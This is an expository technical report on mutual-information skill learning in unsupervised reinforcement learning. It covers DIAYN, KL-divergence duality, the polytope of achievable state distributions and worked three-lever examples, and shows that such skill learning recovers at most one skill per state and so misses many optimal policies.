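# Mutual-information skills as a minimax starting point for unknown rewards

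## Background: learning skills before the reward is known

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts in an environment) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the agent receives at every step and that encodes the task. For a walking robot, it might be the distance covered since the last step. Learning from reward alone takes many steps, and the reward is often hard to obtain because a person may have to supply it, while the practice itself takes almost no human effort. Researchers therefore look for ways to let an agent practise before the task is specified.

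Unsupervised reinforcement learning trains an agent before the reward is known. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) divides it into two stages. During pretraining, the agent interacts with the environment without external reward. During adaptation, a reward becomes available, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm tunes one of the pretrained behaviours to the new task.

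Without a known reward, no behaviour counts as better than any other, which makes it hard to decide what to practise. One common approach is to learn a collection of behaviours, called skills, that an observer could tell apart by the states they lead to. Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how distinguishable the skills are, and an algorithm can maximize it. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) divides skill discovery methods into two classes, those that maximize mutual information and newer ones that push skills apart by a measure of distance between states.

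For some years, nobody had proved whether such practice prepares an agent for a reward it could not foresee. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) showed that the skills leave out the best behaviour for many possible rewards, and that learning more skills does not fix this. However, it also proved that the average of the skills, meaning the behaviour of an agent that picks one of its skills at random and carries it out, is an optimal starting point when an adversary sees the starting point and then chooses the reward that maximizes the agent's loss. This loss is the reward the agent fails to collect plus the distance it has to move from its starting point. The proof covers an ideal form of skill learning and an idealized kind of adaptation, so it is some way from a guarantee about trained robots. As far as Eysenbach and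 his colleagues knew, it was the first proof that unsupervised skill learning is optimal in any sense.

### State distributions and return

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over initial states, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward r(s) assigns a number to every state. Rewards that depend on actions can also be written this way if the state includes the previous action.

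Where a policy spends its time matters more here than which actions it takes. Write P_t(s) for the probability that the agent is in state s at step t. The discounted state distribution of the policy, or state distribution for short, is

ρ(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · P_t(s), with t running over 0, 1, 2, …

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. If an agent's run ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, then ρ(s) is the probability that the run ends in state s. With γ = 0.9, the first ten steps account for about 65% of the weight.

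The return of a policy is its expected discounted reward, again scaled by 1 − γ. Exchanging the sum over time with the sum over states gives

return = (1 − γ) · E[Σ_t γ^t · r(s_t)] = Σ_s ρ(s) · r(s).

The right-hand side is the inner product of two vectors, the state distribution ρ and the reward. It depends on the policy only through ρ, so two policies with the same state distribution earn the same return under every reward on states. For computing return, we can therefore treat a policy as the point ρ, with one coordinate per state. The achievable set C consists of all the points that some policy can reach.

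### Three levers

A very small environment is enough to make the definitions concrete. The agent begins in a start state with three levers in front of it. It pulls one, lands in one of three end states, and stays there for good. The levers differ in where they tend to send it:

| Lever | End state 1 | End state 2 | End state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.3 |

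Strictly speaking, the state distribution also includes the start state. With γ = 0.9, an agent that pulls lever A spends a share of 0.1 in the start state and shares of 0.72, 0.09 and 0.09 in the end states. But the start state's share is 1 − γ under every policy, so it doesn't help tell policies apart, and any reward there is the same for all of them. Leaving it out and dividing the remaining shares by γ gives the rows of the table. When the quantities defined below compare two policies, this only removes a common factor of γ, so this report omits the start state.

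The agent may also choose its lever at random. If it tosses a coin between A and B, its state distribution is the average of their rows, (0.45, 0.45, 0.1).

### Regret, divergence and information

Regret is the best achievable return for a reward minus the return that the agent obtained. Suppose the reward is 1 in end state 3 and 0 elsewhere. Lever C is the best choice and earns 0.3. An agent that pulls lever A earns 0.1, so its regret is 0.2. If the reward is instead for reaching end state 1, lever A is the best choice and earns 0.8. An agent that pulls lever C earns 0.35, so its regret is 0.45.

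The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution q lies from another distribution p:

KL(q‖p) = Σ_s q(s) · log(q(s)/p(s)).

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. From lever A's distribution to lever B's it is 0.8 · log 8 − 0.1 · log 8 = 1.456 nats. The third state contributes nothing because both levers reach it equally often. Lever C is much closer to A, with KL(A‖C) = 0.426. The order of the arguments matters, since KL(C‖A) = 0.479, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. It is also infinite whenever q puts weight on a state to which p gives none, so an agent that moves away from a starting distribution p incurs an infinite divergence if it visits a state that p never visits.

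Mutual information measures how much one random quantity reveals about another. I(x; y) is the KL divergence from the joint distribution of x and y to the distribution they would have if they were independent. Suppose someone pulls one of the three levers, chosen uniformly at random, and reports only the end state. If the report is "state 1", the probability that the lever was A rises from 0.33 to 0.64, while the probability of C falls to 0.28 and of B to 0.08. Averaged over the possible reports, the end state carries 0.237 nats of information about the lever. Identifying the lever with certainty would require log 3, or 1.099 nats, so these levers are rather hard to tell apart from the end state.

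### The duality formula

A single identity links KL divergence to rewards, and the result about starting points depends on it. For two distributions q and p on the same states,

KL(q‖p) = max over r of { E_q[r] − log E_p[exp r] },

where r runs over all functions that assign a number to each state, and E_q and E_p denote averages under q and p. Information theorists call it the Donsker–Varadhan formula, and *Sibson α-Mutual Information and Its Variational Representations* (2024) has the formal statement, with the condition that q gives no weight to a state that p never visits.

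The proof takes two lines. Given any r, tilt p towards the states where r is large by setting p_r(s) = p(s) · exp r(s) / E_p[exp r], which is again a probability distribution. Then

E_q[r] − log E_p[exp r] = E_q[log(p_r/p)] = KL(q‖p) − KL(q‖p_r) ≤ KL(q‖p),

because a KL divergence is never negative. Equality holds exactly when p_r = q, and solving this for r gives the maximizing function

r(s) = log(q(s)/p(s)) + constant.

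The constant drops out, since adding b to r raises both terms by b. (If q is zero somewhere that p is not, the logarithm there is minus infinity, and ordinary functions r only approach the maximum.)

Since r can assign any number to each state, we can read it as a reward. The maximizing reward is high in states visited more often under q than under p, and low in states visited more often under p. If q is lever A and p is lever B, the maximizing reward is (log 8, −log 8, 0), or about (2.08, −2.08, 0). Its average under lever A is 1.456, and the second term of the formula is log 1 = 0, so the result is the divergence computed above. A reward of 1 in end state 1 and 0 elsewhere gives only 0.8 − 0.159 = 0.641.

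Gangwani, Peng and Zhou (2020) had already used the identity in reinforcement learning, in *Harnessing Distribution Ratio Estimators for Learning Agents with Quality and Diversity*, to train a group of policies that all perform a task well in different ways. They applied it to the distributions over states and actions that two policies produce. One of the estimators they studied finds the maximizing function from samples, which recovers the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions, up to the constant.

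The same identity also solves the converse problem, in which r is fixed and an agent that knows its reward is penalized for moving away from p. The agent chooses q to maximize E_q[r] − KL(q‖p). Rearranging the identity gives E_q[r] − KL(q‖p) = log E_p[exp r] − KL(q‖p_r), so the maximum is log E_p[exp r], attained when q is the tilted distribution p_r. *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (2023) also gives this result and calls p_r the Gibbs distribution. The maximum is over every distribution that satisfies the condition on p, including any that no policy can produce in the environment.

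### The mutual-information objective

Let z stand for a skill, p(z) for the probability of choosing it, and ρ(s | z) for its state distribution. The average state distribution is ρ(s) = Σ_z p(z) · ρ(s | z). Mutual-information skill learning, which Eysenbach and colleagues abbreviate to MISL, maximizes

I(s; z) = E_{p(z)} E_{ρ(s | z)} [log ρ(s | z) − log ρ(s)] = E_{p(z)} [KL(ρ(s | z) ‖ ρ(s))].

The second form is the useful one for geometry because it writes mutual information as the average divergence from each skill's state distribution to the mean of those distributions. A set of skills therefore scores well when its state distributions are far from their mean.

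If the agent pulls each of the three levers with probability one third, the mean is (0.417, 0.417, 0.167). Levers A and B each lie 0.328 nats from it and lever C only 0.054, which averages to the 0.237 found above. The agent can also choose the probabilities. If it never pulls C and pulls A and B with probability one half each, the mean shifts to (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), both remaining levers lie 0.310 nats away, and the mutual information is 0.310. Dropping C increases the mutual information because C is too near the middle to be easily recognized.

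### How DIAYN approximates it

An algorithm cannot usually compute I(s; z) directly, since it would have to sum over every state and every skill. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity Is All You Need*, found a workable substitute, and the method took its name, DIAYN, from the title. It rests on writing the same quantity the other way round. By Bayes' rule ρ(s | z)/ρ(s) = p(z | s)/p(z), so

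I(s; z) = E[log p(z | s) − log p(z)],

where p(z | s) is the probability that skill z was at work, given that the agent is in state s. This posterior is still out of reach, so DIAYN trains a neural network q(z | s) to guess the skill from the state. Putting the guess in place of the true posterior can only lower the expression, and the loss is exactly the average KL divergence between the two. The result is a lower bound on the mutual information, which becomes tight when the classifier is perfect.

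Training then runs as a loop. At the beginning of an episode the algorithm draws a skill z from a fixed uniform distribution and keeps it until the episode ends. The policy, a single network that receives both the state and z as input, acts and earns at each step the artificial reward

log q(z | s) − log p(z),

which is high in states where the classifier recognizes the skill. The classifier meanwhile trains on the states just visited. The policy and the classifier improve the same objective, so the procedure is cooperative and avoids much of the instability of methods that set two networks against each other.

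In the three-lever example, with equally likely skills and a perfect classifier, an agent following skill A gets a reward of log(0.64 · 3) = 0.652 for landing in state 1, −1.427 for state 2 and −0.511 for state 3. The average, weighted by how often lever A leads to each state, is 0.328, which equals the divergence of lever A's state distribution from the mean distribution. A classifier that always assigns each skill probability one third would give zero reward in every state, so the bound would be zero although the true information is 0.237.

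Two further choices in DIAYN matter for the comparison with theory. The classifier uses states rather than actions, because some actions have no visible effect. For example, an observer can't tell how hard a robot arm squeezes a cup if the cup does not move. The method also adds a bonus for randomness in the actions. The rationale is that a skill that acts randomly and remains recognizable must stay in states far from those the other skills visit. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues gave this bonus a weight of 0.1 in their experiments on simulated robots.

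*Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) still introduces skill discovery with the same classifier bound and artificial reward, although its own method starts from recorded reference motions.

### The idealization behind the theory

A practical method like DIAYN adjusts a network's weights and, in some variants, the probabilities p(z) as well. The two interact, which makes the outcome hard to analyse. Eysenbach and colleagues removed this difficulty by treating every policy as a possible z. They combine the network's weights and the skill code into one label, so that each setting of the pair is its own z with a fixed state distribution ρ(s | z), and only p(z) is left to learn. Skill learning then assigns probabilities to a fixed set of policies rather than changing the policies themselves. Almost all of them get zero probability, and the theory calls the few with non-zero probability "skills".

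When the distributions ρ(s | z) are fixed, maximizing I(s; z) over p(z) computes the capacity of a channel in which the policy is the message sent and the visited state is the signal received. Empowerment is also a channel capacity. *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2024) defines it as the greatest mutual information between skills and the states in which they end.

The simplification assumes that training finds the true maximum. It leaves out the classifier's errors, the limits of a single network that has to represent every skill, and DIAYN's bonus for random actions.

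DIAYN deliberately holds p(z) uniform, whereas the theory varies only p(z). An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, learned p(z), and when Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues ran both methods on a simulated two-legged runner called half-cheetah, the earlier one soon sampled only a handful of its skills. Skills that were already distinct were sampled more often, so they got more training and became more distinct still. The mismatch between DIAYN and the theory is smaller than it looks, because several skill codes can learn the same behaviour, so a uniform distribution over codes can produce a non-uniform distribution over policies. With four codes and three levers, for example, two codes can learn to pull A and two to pull B. The end state then carries 0.310 nats about the code, the same as it carries about the lever when the agent chooses between A and B with equal probability. Given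 enough codes, uniform sampling can approximate any p(z) over a finite number of policies as closely as one likes, so the gap between DIAYN and the ideal depends mainly on whether its training reaches the right distribution over policies.

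## Which state distributions are achievable, and which are optimal for some reward

The idealized skill learner considers every policy and compares them only by their state distributions, so we need to know which distributions the environment allows. An agent that can randomize has infinitely many policies, so we can't check them one by one, but a finite list of linear conditions describes the whole set of achievable distributions.

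### The flow constraints

The conditions are easiest to write for ρ(s, a), the discounted share of time in which the agent is in state s and takes action a there. Summing ρ(s, a) over the actions gives back ρ(s). With p₀ for the distribution over initial states, the conditions are

ρ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state s and action a,

Σ_a ρ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) · p₀(s′) + γ · Σ_{s,a} p(s′ | s, a) · ρ(s, a) for every state s′.

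The inequality only rules out negative shares of time. For each state s′, the equation balances the share of time the agent spends there, on the left, against the ways of getting there, on the right. The agent may start in s′, which contributes p₀(s′) times 1 − γ, the weight of the first step. Or it may arrive from some state s by some action a, and this term is multiplied by γ because the arrival comes one step later. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024), which uses the same description for episodes of fixed length, calls this the conservation of probability flow.

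The flow equations already imply that the shares add up to 1. If their total is T, adding the equations over all states gives T = (1 − γ) + γT, so T = 1.

Lever A with γ = 0.9 illustrates the equations. No action leads back to the start state, so that state's share is 1 − γ = 0.1. End state 1 receives 0.9 · 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.072 from the start state and 0.9 times its own share from itself. Its share x therefore satisfies x = 0.072 + 0.9x, which gives x = 0.72, as before.

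Every policy satisfies these conditions. Conversely, any solution comes from a policy, which we find by normalizing:

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ_b ρ(s, b).

In a state with no visits, the policy can choose any action. With this policy fixed, the flow equations are a linear system for the state shares, which has exactly one solution when γ < 1. The policy therefore produces the ρ we began with.

The achievable state-action distributions form a bounded set defined by finitely many linear conditions. Such a set is a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid such as a cube or a pyramid, possibly in many dimensions. Summing over actions is a linear map, so it turns this polytope into another polytope, the set C of achievable state distributions.

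### Mixing two policies

Because the conditions are linear, if ρ₁ and ρ₂ are achievable, so is their weighted average λρ₁ + (1 − λ)ρ₂ for any λ between 0 and 1. Eysenbach and colleagues describe two ways to produce this average.

The obvious way is to toss a biased coin at the start of each episode, follow policy π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise, and stick with the choice until the episode ends. The agent then has to remember the toss. A single Markov policy, which looks only at the current state, achieves the same distribution:

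π_λ(a | s) = λ(s) · π₁(a | s) + (1 − λ(s)) · π₂(a | s), with λ(s) = λρ₁(s) / (λρ₁(s) + (1 − λ)ρ₂(s)).

By Bayes' rule, λ(s) is the probability that the coin picked π₁, given that the agent is in state s. In each state the mixture therefore leans towards the policy that visits that state more often.

Suppose an agent starts in a hall, where it can stay or step out into a garden that it can never leave, and γ is again 0.9. Policy π₁ always stays, so its distribution over (hall, garden) is (1, 0). Policy π₂ leaves at once and has (0.1, 0.9). Mixing the two distributions equally gives (0.55, 0.45). The formula gives λ(hall) = 0.5/0.55 = 10/11, so the single policy stays with probability 10/11 at each step in the hall and leaves with probability 1/11. The flow equation for the hall is x = 0.1 + 0.9 · (10/11) · x, which gives x = 0.55, matching the mixture.

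Tossing a fair coin at every step does not work, because the agent has to win every toss to stay in the hall and would spend only 0.1/(1 − 0.45) = 0.18 of its time there.

The two correct constructions differ in individual runs. With one toss per episode, half the runs never leave the hall, whereas under the single Markov policy any run that goes on long enough will almost surely leave. Both get the same return under any reward on states, since return depends only on ρ.

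### Why the vertices are enough

A vertex of C is a point in C that is not a mixture of other points in C. Eysenbach and colleagues use two facts from convex analysis to connect vertices with rewards.

For every reward on states, some optimal policy has its state distribution at a vertex of the achievable set. Any achievable ρ is a weighted average of the vertices, ρ = Σ_i w_i v_i. Return is linear in ρ, so the return of ρ is the same weighted average of the vertices' returns. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so some vertex has a return at least as high as that of ρ.

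Every vertex is also optimal for some reward. Take a vertex v and let K be the set of all mixtures of the other vertices. K is convex and closed and does not contain v, so by the separation theorem for convex sets, there is a vector r whose inner product with v is larger than its inner product with any point of K. Since r has one number per state, we can use it as a reward, and v then has a higher expected reward than every other point of C.

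The first fact is only that some optimal policy is at a vertex, because policies can tie for optimal. Under a constant reward, for example, all policies are optimal.

### The three levers as a triangle

If we draw the three end states as the corners of an equilateral triangle, each point in the triangle stands for a distribution over them. Lever A lies near corner 1 and lever B near corner 2, both close to the side that joins those corners, because each reaches end state 3 only a tenth of the time. Lever C lies directly above the midpoint of A and B. The achievable set is the smaller, flatter triangle that connects the levers, with a long base from A to B and a low peak at C. No policy can achieve a distribution outside this smaller triangle, and in particular none reaches end state 3 with probability above 0.3.

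Each lever is the best choice for some reward:

| Reward in end states 1, 2, 3 | Return of A | Return of B | Return of C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.35 | A |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.35 | B |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | C |
| 1, 0, 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.95 | A |
| 1, 0, 3 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.25 | C |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | A and B |

If end state 1 has a reward of 1 and end state 2 has a reward of 0, lever C is better than A when end state 3 has a reward above 2.25. In the last row, A and B tie, as does every mixture of the two, so the whole base of the triangle is optimal.

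### Deterministic policies that are not vertices

A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. Every vertex of the set of achievable state distributions can be produced by a deterministic policy, but some deterministic policies can produce distributions that aren't vertices.

If we add a lever D that leads to the end states with probabilities (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), always pulling it is a deterministic policy. But an agent gets the same distribution by pulling C half the time and A and B a quarter of the time each, so D lies inside the triangle. D's return is a weighted average of the returns of A, B and C, so it is never better than the best of them, and it matches the best only when every end state has the same reward.

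*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the vertices of the set of achievable state-action distributions are exactly the distributions of deterministic policies. Suppose a deterministic policy's distribution were a mixture of two other achievable distributions. The policy gives zero probability to every action it doesn't take, and two non-negative numbers can only average to zero if both are zero. Both components must then take the same actions as the policy in every state it visits, so they have the same distribution as the policy. Conversely, for each vertex, some reward makes it the unique optimum. Every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so that policy's distribution must be the vertex.

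A counting argument also shows that vertices correspond to deterministic policies. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes this argument for long-run average cost, and it carries over to discounting. There are |S| · |A| unknown shares and |S| independent equations, so at a vertex at least |S| · (|A| − 1) shares must be zero. At most |S| shares are then positive, which means one action per state if the agent visits every state. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, prove that deterministic policies generate the extreme points even with infinitely many states and no discounting, provided the total time spent is finite.

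The two polytopes differ because summing over actions is a projection, like casting a shadow. When light shines along a cube's long diagonal, the shadow is a hexagon, and two of the cube's eight corners fall inside it. Each corner of the hexagon still comes from a corner of the cube. Likewise, every vertex of C is the state distribution of some deterministic policy, but some deterministic policies have state distributions in the interior of C.

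### Rewards that depend on actions

A reward that depends only on the state cannot penalize effort. If two levers had the same odds but one was heavier, they would correspond to the same point of C, so no such reward could favour the lighter one. Adding the previous action to the state, as described earlier, is enough if the reward depends on the action and the state it led to. If the reward depends on the action and the state in which the agent took it, the new state must also include that earlier state.

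With the lever included in the state, the three end states become twelve, three for each of the four levers. Lever D now has three end states that no other lever reaches, so its state distribution is a vertex, and a reward for having pulled D makes D the best choice.

However, this also changes the skill-learning problem. The end state now identifies the lever with certainty, so four equally likely levers give log 4 (1.386 nats) of information even if they all lead to the same place. Skills could then reach the maximum score without having different effects on the world.

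### How many vertices there can be

An agent with |A| actions in each of |S| states has |A|^|S| deterministic policies. Every vertex of C is the state distribution of at least one of them, so C has at most |A|^|S| vertices, and it can have far fewer. In the three-lever example, if we allow three actions in each of the four states (with no effect in the end states), there are 3⁴ = 81 deterministic policies but only three vertices. By contrast, Eysenbach and colleagues draw an environment with five states and two actions in which every deterministic policy has its own vertex.

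The number of vertices can grow exponentially with the number of states even in a simple environment. Suppose the agent starts in one of m rooms, chosen at random. Each room has a left and a right door, and each door leads to its own dead end, so there are 3m states. A deterministic policy picks one door per room, and a reward of 1 only in the chosen dead ends makes that policy the only optimal one. The achievable set therefore has 2^m vertices. Ten rooms give 30 states and 1,024 vertices, and twenty rooms give 60 states and over a million vertices.

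### The vertex discovery problem

These two facts suggest that an agent that doesn't yet know the reward could aim to find the smallest set of policies that includes at least one at every vertex of C. Eysenbach and colleagues call this the vertex discovery problem. An agent with such a set would have an optimal policy for any reward on states and would only need to compare returns to find it. In the lever example the answer is A, B and C, but the earlier calculation suggests that maximizing mutual information gives only A and B.

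Learning an optimal policy for each reward that is positive for only one action in one state does not always yield an optimal policy for every reward. Eysenbach and colleagues give a counterexample with three states, two actions, a uniformly random initial state and γ = 0.5. If the reward is 1 in states 1 and 2, the best policy stays in whichever of those two states it is in. None of the policies learned from the single-action rewards does this, because each is optimized to repeat one particular transition from any starting state.

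Eysenbach and colleagues knew of no tractable algorithm that solves the problem exactly. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, pointed out that the problem is equivalent to a known one in multi-objective reinforcement learning: finding a set of policies that contains an optimal one for every weighting of the objectives. Here each state is an objective, and its weight is the reward there. (Their formal definition also admits policies that only tie for best. Under a constant reward every policy ties, so the definition has to mean the smallest such set.) Their algorithm, SFOLS, repeatedly picks a weighting for which the policies found so far might not include an optimal one, learns an optimal policy for it, and adds that policy to the set. It stops when the set can't be improved for any weighting.

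In principle this solves the problem, but the number of weightings to check can grow exponentially with the number of objectives, as Alegre and colleagues acknowledge, and there are as many objectives as states. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) claim in *Task Adaptation from Skills* that another algorithm, PWSEP, can also discover all the vertices. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. But any algorithm that solves the problem must find a separate policy for each vertex, which with twenty rooms means over a million policies.

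An agent may not need the whole set of optimal policies if it can recombine the ones it has. Alegre and colleagues do this with a rule called generalized policy improvement. For each stored policy and each available action, the agent predicts the return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards, then takes the action with the highest prediction. On Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid-world benchmark with two objectives, SFOLS needed 13 iterations to collect the full set, but with this rule the agent was optimal for every weighting from the third iteration. In the rooms example, a single stored policy would be enough, because the agent's actions after passing through a door make no difference.

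## Which skills mutual information selects, and which optimal policies it leaves out

Mutual-information skill learning distributes probability over policies so that the visited state gives as much information as possible about the policy. Its objective involves neither rewards nor vertices, but every skill in the best distribution lies at a vertex of the achievable set, and all skills are equally far from their mean. These two properties determine which optimal policies the agent learns.

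### Skills lie at vertices

Suppose a skill z has probability p(z), but its state distribution is not a vertex. It is then a weighted average of vertices, ρ(s | z) = Σ_i w_i v_i(s). Take the probability away from this skill and give the share w_i · p(z) to a policy at each vertex v_i. The mean ρ stays where it was, because the vertices together contribute exactly what the skill contributed. The average divergence from the mean goes up, because

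Σ_i w_i · KL(v_i ‖ ρ) = KL(ρ(s | z) ‖ ρ) + Σ_i w_i · KL(v_i ‖ ρ(s | z)).

This follows from writing log(v_i/ρ) as log(v_i/ρ(s | z)) + log(ρ(s | z)/ρ) and averaging. The last sum is positive whenever the skill mixes two or more vertices, so the split raises the mutual information by p(z) times that sum. A distribution that uses a non-vertex skill therefore cannot maximize mutual information.

Lever D from the previous section leads to the end states with probabilities (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). If D is the agent's only skill, the end state carries no information about the skill. If the agent instead pulls C half the time and A and B a quarter of the time each, it reaches each end state as often as before, but the end state now carries 0.187 nats of information about the lever.

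Eysenbach and colleagues prove the result in one sentence, by moving the probability from the interior point to "the vertex". The probability needs to be split among several vertices, because moving all of it to one vertex also moves the mean and can reduce the mutual information. For example, if the skills are A and D, moving D's probability to A leaves one skill and no mutual information.

The same result holds for communication channels, with messages in place of policies. *Intrinsic Capacity* (2017) proves that a distribution over messages that maximizes information never uses a message whose signal distribution is a mixture of those of the other messages in use. It also proves that if every message's signal distribution is a mixture of those of some smaller set of messages, that smaller set is enough to reach the maximum. A skill learner can therefore ignore the infinitely many randomized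 policies and consider only the finitely many vertices.

### All skills are equally far from the mean

The next step is to find out which vertices get probability. The mutual information can be written as

I(s; z) = Σ_z p(z) Σ_s ρ(s | z) log ρ(s | z) − Σ_s ρ(s) log ρ(s).

Its derivative with respect to p(z) is KL(ρ(s | z) ‖ ρ) − 1. The −1 is the same for every policy, so moving a small probability ε from policy z to policy z′ changes the information by about ε times the difference between their divergences from the mean. The move pays off whenever z′ is farther from the mean than z. At the maximum no such move can be left, which gives two conditions:

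KL(ρ(s | z) ‖ ρ) = d_max for every policy with p(z) > 0,

KL(ρ(s | z) ‖ ρ) ≤ d_max for every other policy.

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the general optimality conditions for constrained maximization, applied to this problem. The mutual information is the average of the skills' divergences, which all equal d_max, so d_max is the maximum mutual information.

Eysenbach and colleagues need only the result derived here, that any maximum meets the two conditions. *Intrinsic Capacity* cites a theorem by Gallager showing that the converse also holds. Because mutual information is concave in p(z), any distribution that meets both conditions is a maximum, so a proposed solution is easy to check by hand.

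We can picture the second condition by drawing a closed curve around the mean through all points at divergence d_max from it. The whole achievable set lies inside or on this curve, and the skills are among the vertices that touch it. Eysenbach and colleagues computed the skills for randomly generated three-state environments, and in their plots the skills are at vertices on such a curve.

Together, the skills therefore visit every state the agent can reach. If a policy reached a state that no skill visits, the policy's divergence from the mean would be infinite, but d_max is at most log |S|.

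The conditions also let us write down a reward for which a given skill is the best policy. Take r(s) = log(ρ(s | z)/ρ(s)), which is the artificial reward that DIAYN pays when its classifier is perfect. Under this reward a policy with state distribution q earns

E_q[r] = KL(q ‖ ρ) − KL(q ‖ ρ(s | z)) ≤ d_max − KL(q ‖ ρ(s | z)).

The skill earns d_max, and any policy with a different state distribution earns less. So when mutual information is at its maximum, each skill is already the best policy for its own training reward, and further training on that reward would not change its state distribution (ignoring DIAYN's bonus for random actions).

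Several sets of skills can reach the maximum, but they all have the same mean. If two optimal distributions over policies had different means, averaging the two distributions would give more information than either, because the first term in the formula for I(s; z) is linear in p(z) and the second, the entropy of the mean, is strictly concave. Beigi (2016), in *On the Optimality of Time Division for Broadcast Channels*, proves this uniqueness for any channel. He also distinguishes between the messages that lie at distance d_max from the mean and those that some optimal distribution uses. Every message that an optimal distribution uses lies at distance d_max, but for some channels there are messages at that distance that no optimal distribution uses.

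### The missed lever

As suspected, an agent facing the three levers learns only two of them. When A and B each have probability one half, each is 0.310 nats from their mean (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), as computed earlier, while C is only 0.154 nats from it. Both conditions hold, so this split maximizes the information and C gets no probability. Moving a tenth of the probability to C, half of it from A and half from B, would lower the information from 0.310 to 0.292 nats.

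If someone then offers a reward of 1 for end state 3, the better of the agent's two skills earns 0.1, whereas lever C would earn 0.3. Adding more skill codes would not help, because they would only duplicate A and B.

C is the best lever for reaching end state 3, but the objective measures how recognizable a lever is overall. To see how extreme C would have to be, vary its probability of reaching end state 3 and split the rest evenly between end states 1 and 2:

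| C's probability of end state 3 | Divergence of C from (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), in nats | Probability that the learner gives C | Best skill's return for a reward of 1 in end state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.154 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.39 | 0.294 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.311 | 0.001 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.138 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.363 | 0.333 | 0.8 |

The threshold is about 0.399. Just below it, the agent lacks a lever almost four times as good for this reward as the ones it has. Exactly at the threshold, C lies at distance d_max but still gets no probability, because any weight on C would move the mean from its unique value. Beigi's distinction allows for this case.

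Just above the threshold, C is a skill only in a formal sense, because its optimal probability is so small. A learner such as DIAYN, which draws its codes uniformly, would need more than 700 codes for each code's probability to be that small.

### At most one skill per state

The equal-distance condition also limits the number of skills. Each skill adds one equation, which sets its divergence from the mean equal to d_max. The unknowns are d_max and the mean, which has |S| − 1 free coordinates because its entries sum to 1. With |S| skills there are as many equations as unknowns, so another skill could satisfy its equation only by coincidence. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that mutual-information skill learning finds at most |S| distinct skills.

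The paper assumes that the vertices are not "concyclic", with KL divergence as the measure of distance. Roughly, this means that no point is equally far from more than |S| vertices. The assumption can fail. Suppose six levers lead to three end states with the six orderings of the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). All six distributions are 0.201 nats from the uniform distribution (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so an agent that pulls each lever with probability one sixth meets both conditions. It has six distinct skills, more than the number of states even counting the start state.

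The agent does not need all six skills. Pulling the levers with (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) equally often gives the same mean and the same 0.201 nats. In general, |S| skills are always enough. The entropy of the mean is constant across all distributions p(z) over the vertices that produce the optimal mean, so the information is linear in p(z). Producing that mean imposes |S| linear equations on p(z), which also make the probabilities add up to 1. Maximizing a linear function of non-negative unknowns under |S| linear equations always has a solution with at most |S| non-zero unknowns.

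Information theorists know this bound for channels, where it holds even with infinitely many possible messages. The general proof is due to Witsenhausen and uses a theorem by Dubins about the extreme points of a convex set cut by hyperplanes. *Transceiver Design with Low-Precision Analog-to-Digital Conversion* (2008) adapts the proof to senders with limited average power. *On the Capacity-Achieving Input of the Gaussian Channel with Polar Quantization* (2022) uses the same theorem to show that a channel whose receiver distinguishes a finite number of signals needs at most that many messages. The classical result requires no regularity condition, but it guarantees only that some optimal distribution is within the bound, whereas the lemma of Eysenbach and colleagues covers all optimal distributions.

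The number of skills can also be well below the number of states. *The Binomial Channel* (Favano, Baniasadi and colleagues, 2026) studies a sender who picks a number x between 0 and 1 and a receiver who sees how many of n trials succeeded, where each succeeds with probability x. In our terms, the agent chooses x and the end state is the number of successes, which has n + 1 possible values. When n is at least 2, there are infinitely many optimal policies, because for every x₀ some reward on the end state has expected value −(x − x₀)², which only x = x₀ maximizes. Favano and colleagues prove that the information-maximizing distribution over x is unique and always includes 0 and 1. It uses at most about n/2 values of x, and at least on the order of √(n log log n). Earlier numerical work led to the conjecture that the number of values grows as n^(3/4).

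### Far fewer skills than optimal policies

The achievable set can have up to |A|^|S| vertices, each optimal for some reward, but the learner finds at most |S| skills if the regularity condition holds. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude in their Theorem 6.4 that, in general, skill learning that maximizes I(s; z) does not recover all optimal policies. The three-lever example already proves this, and the counting argument shows how many optimal policies can be missed. In an environment with five states and two actions where every deterministic policy has its own vertex, there are 32 vertices and, under the condition, at most five skills.

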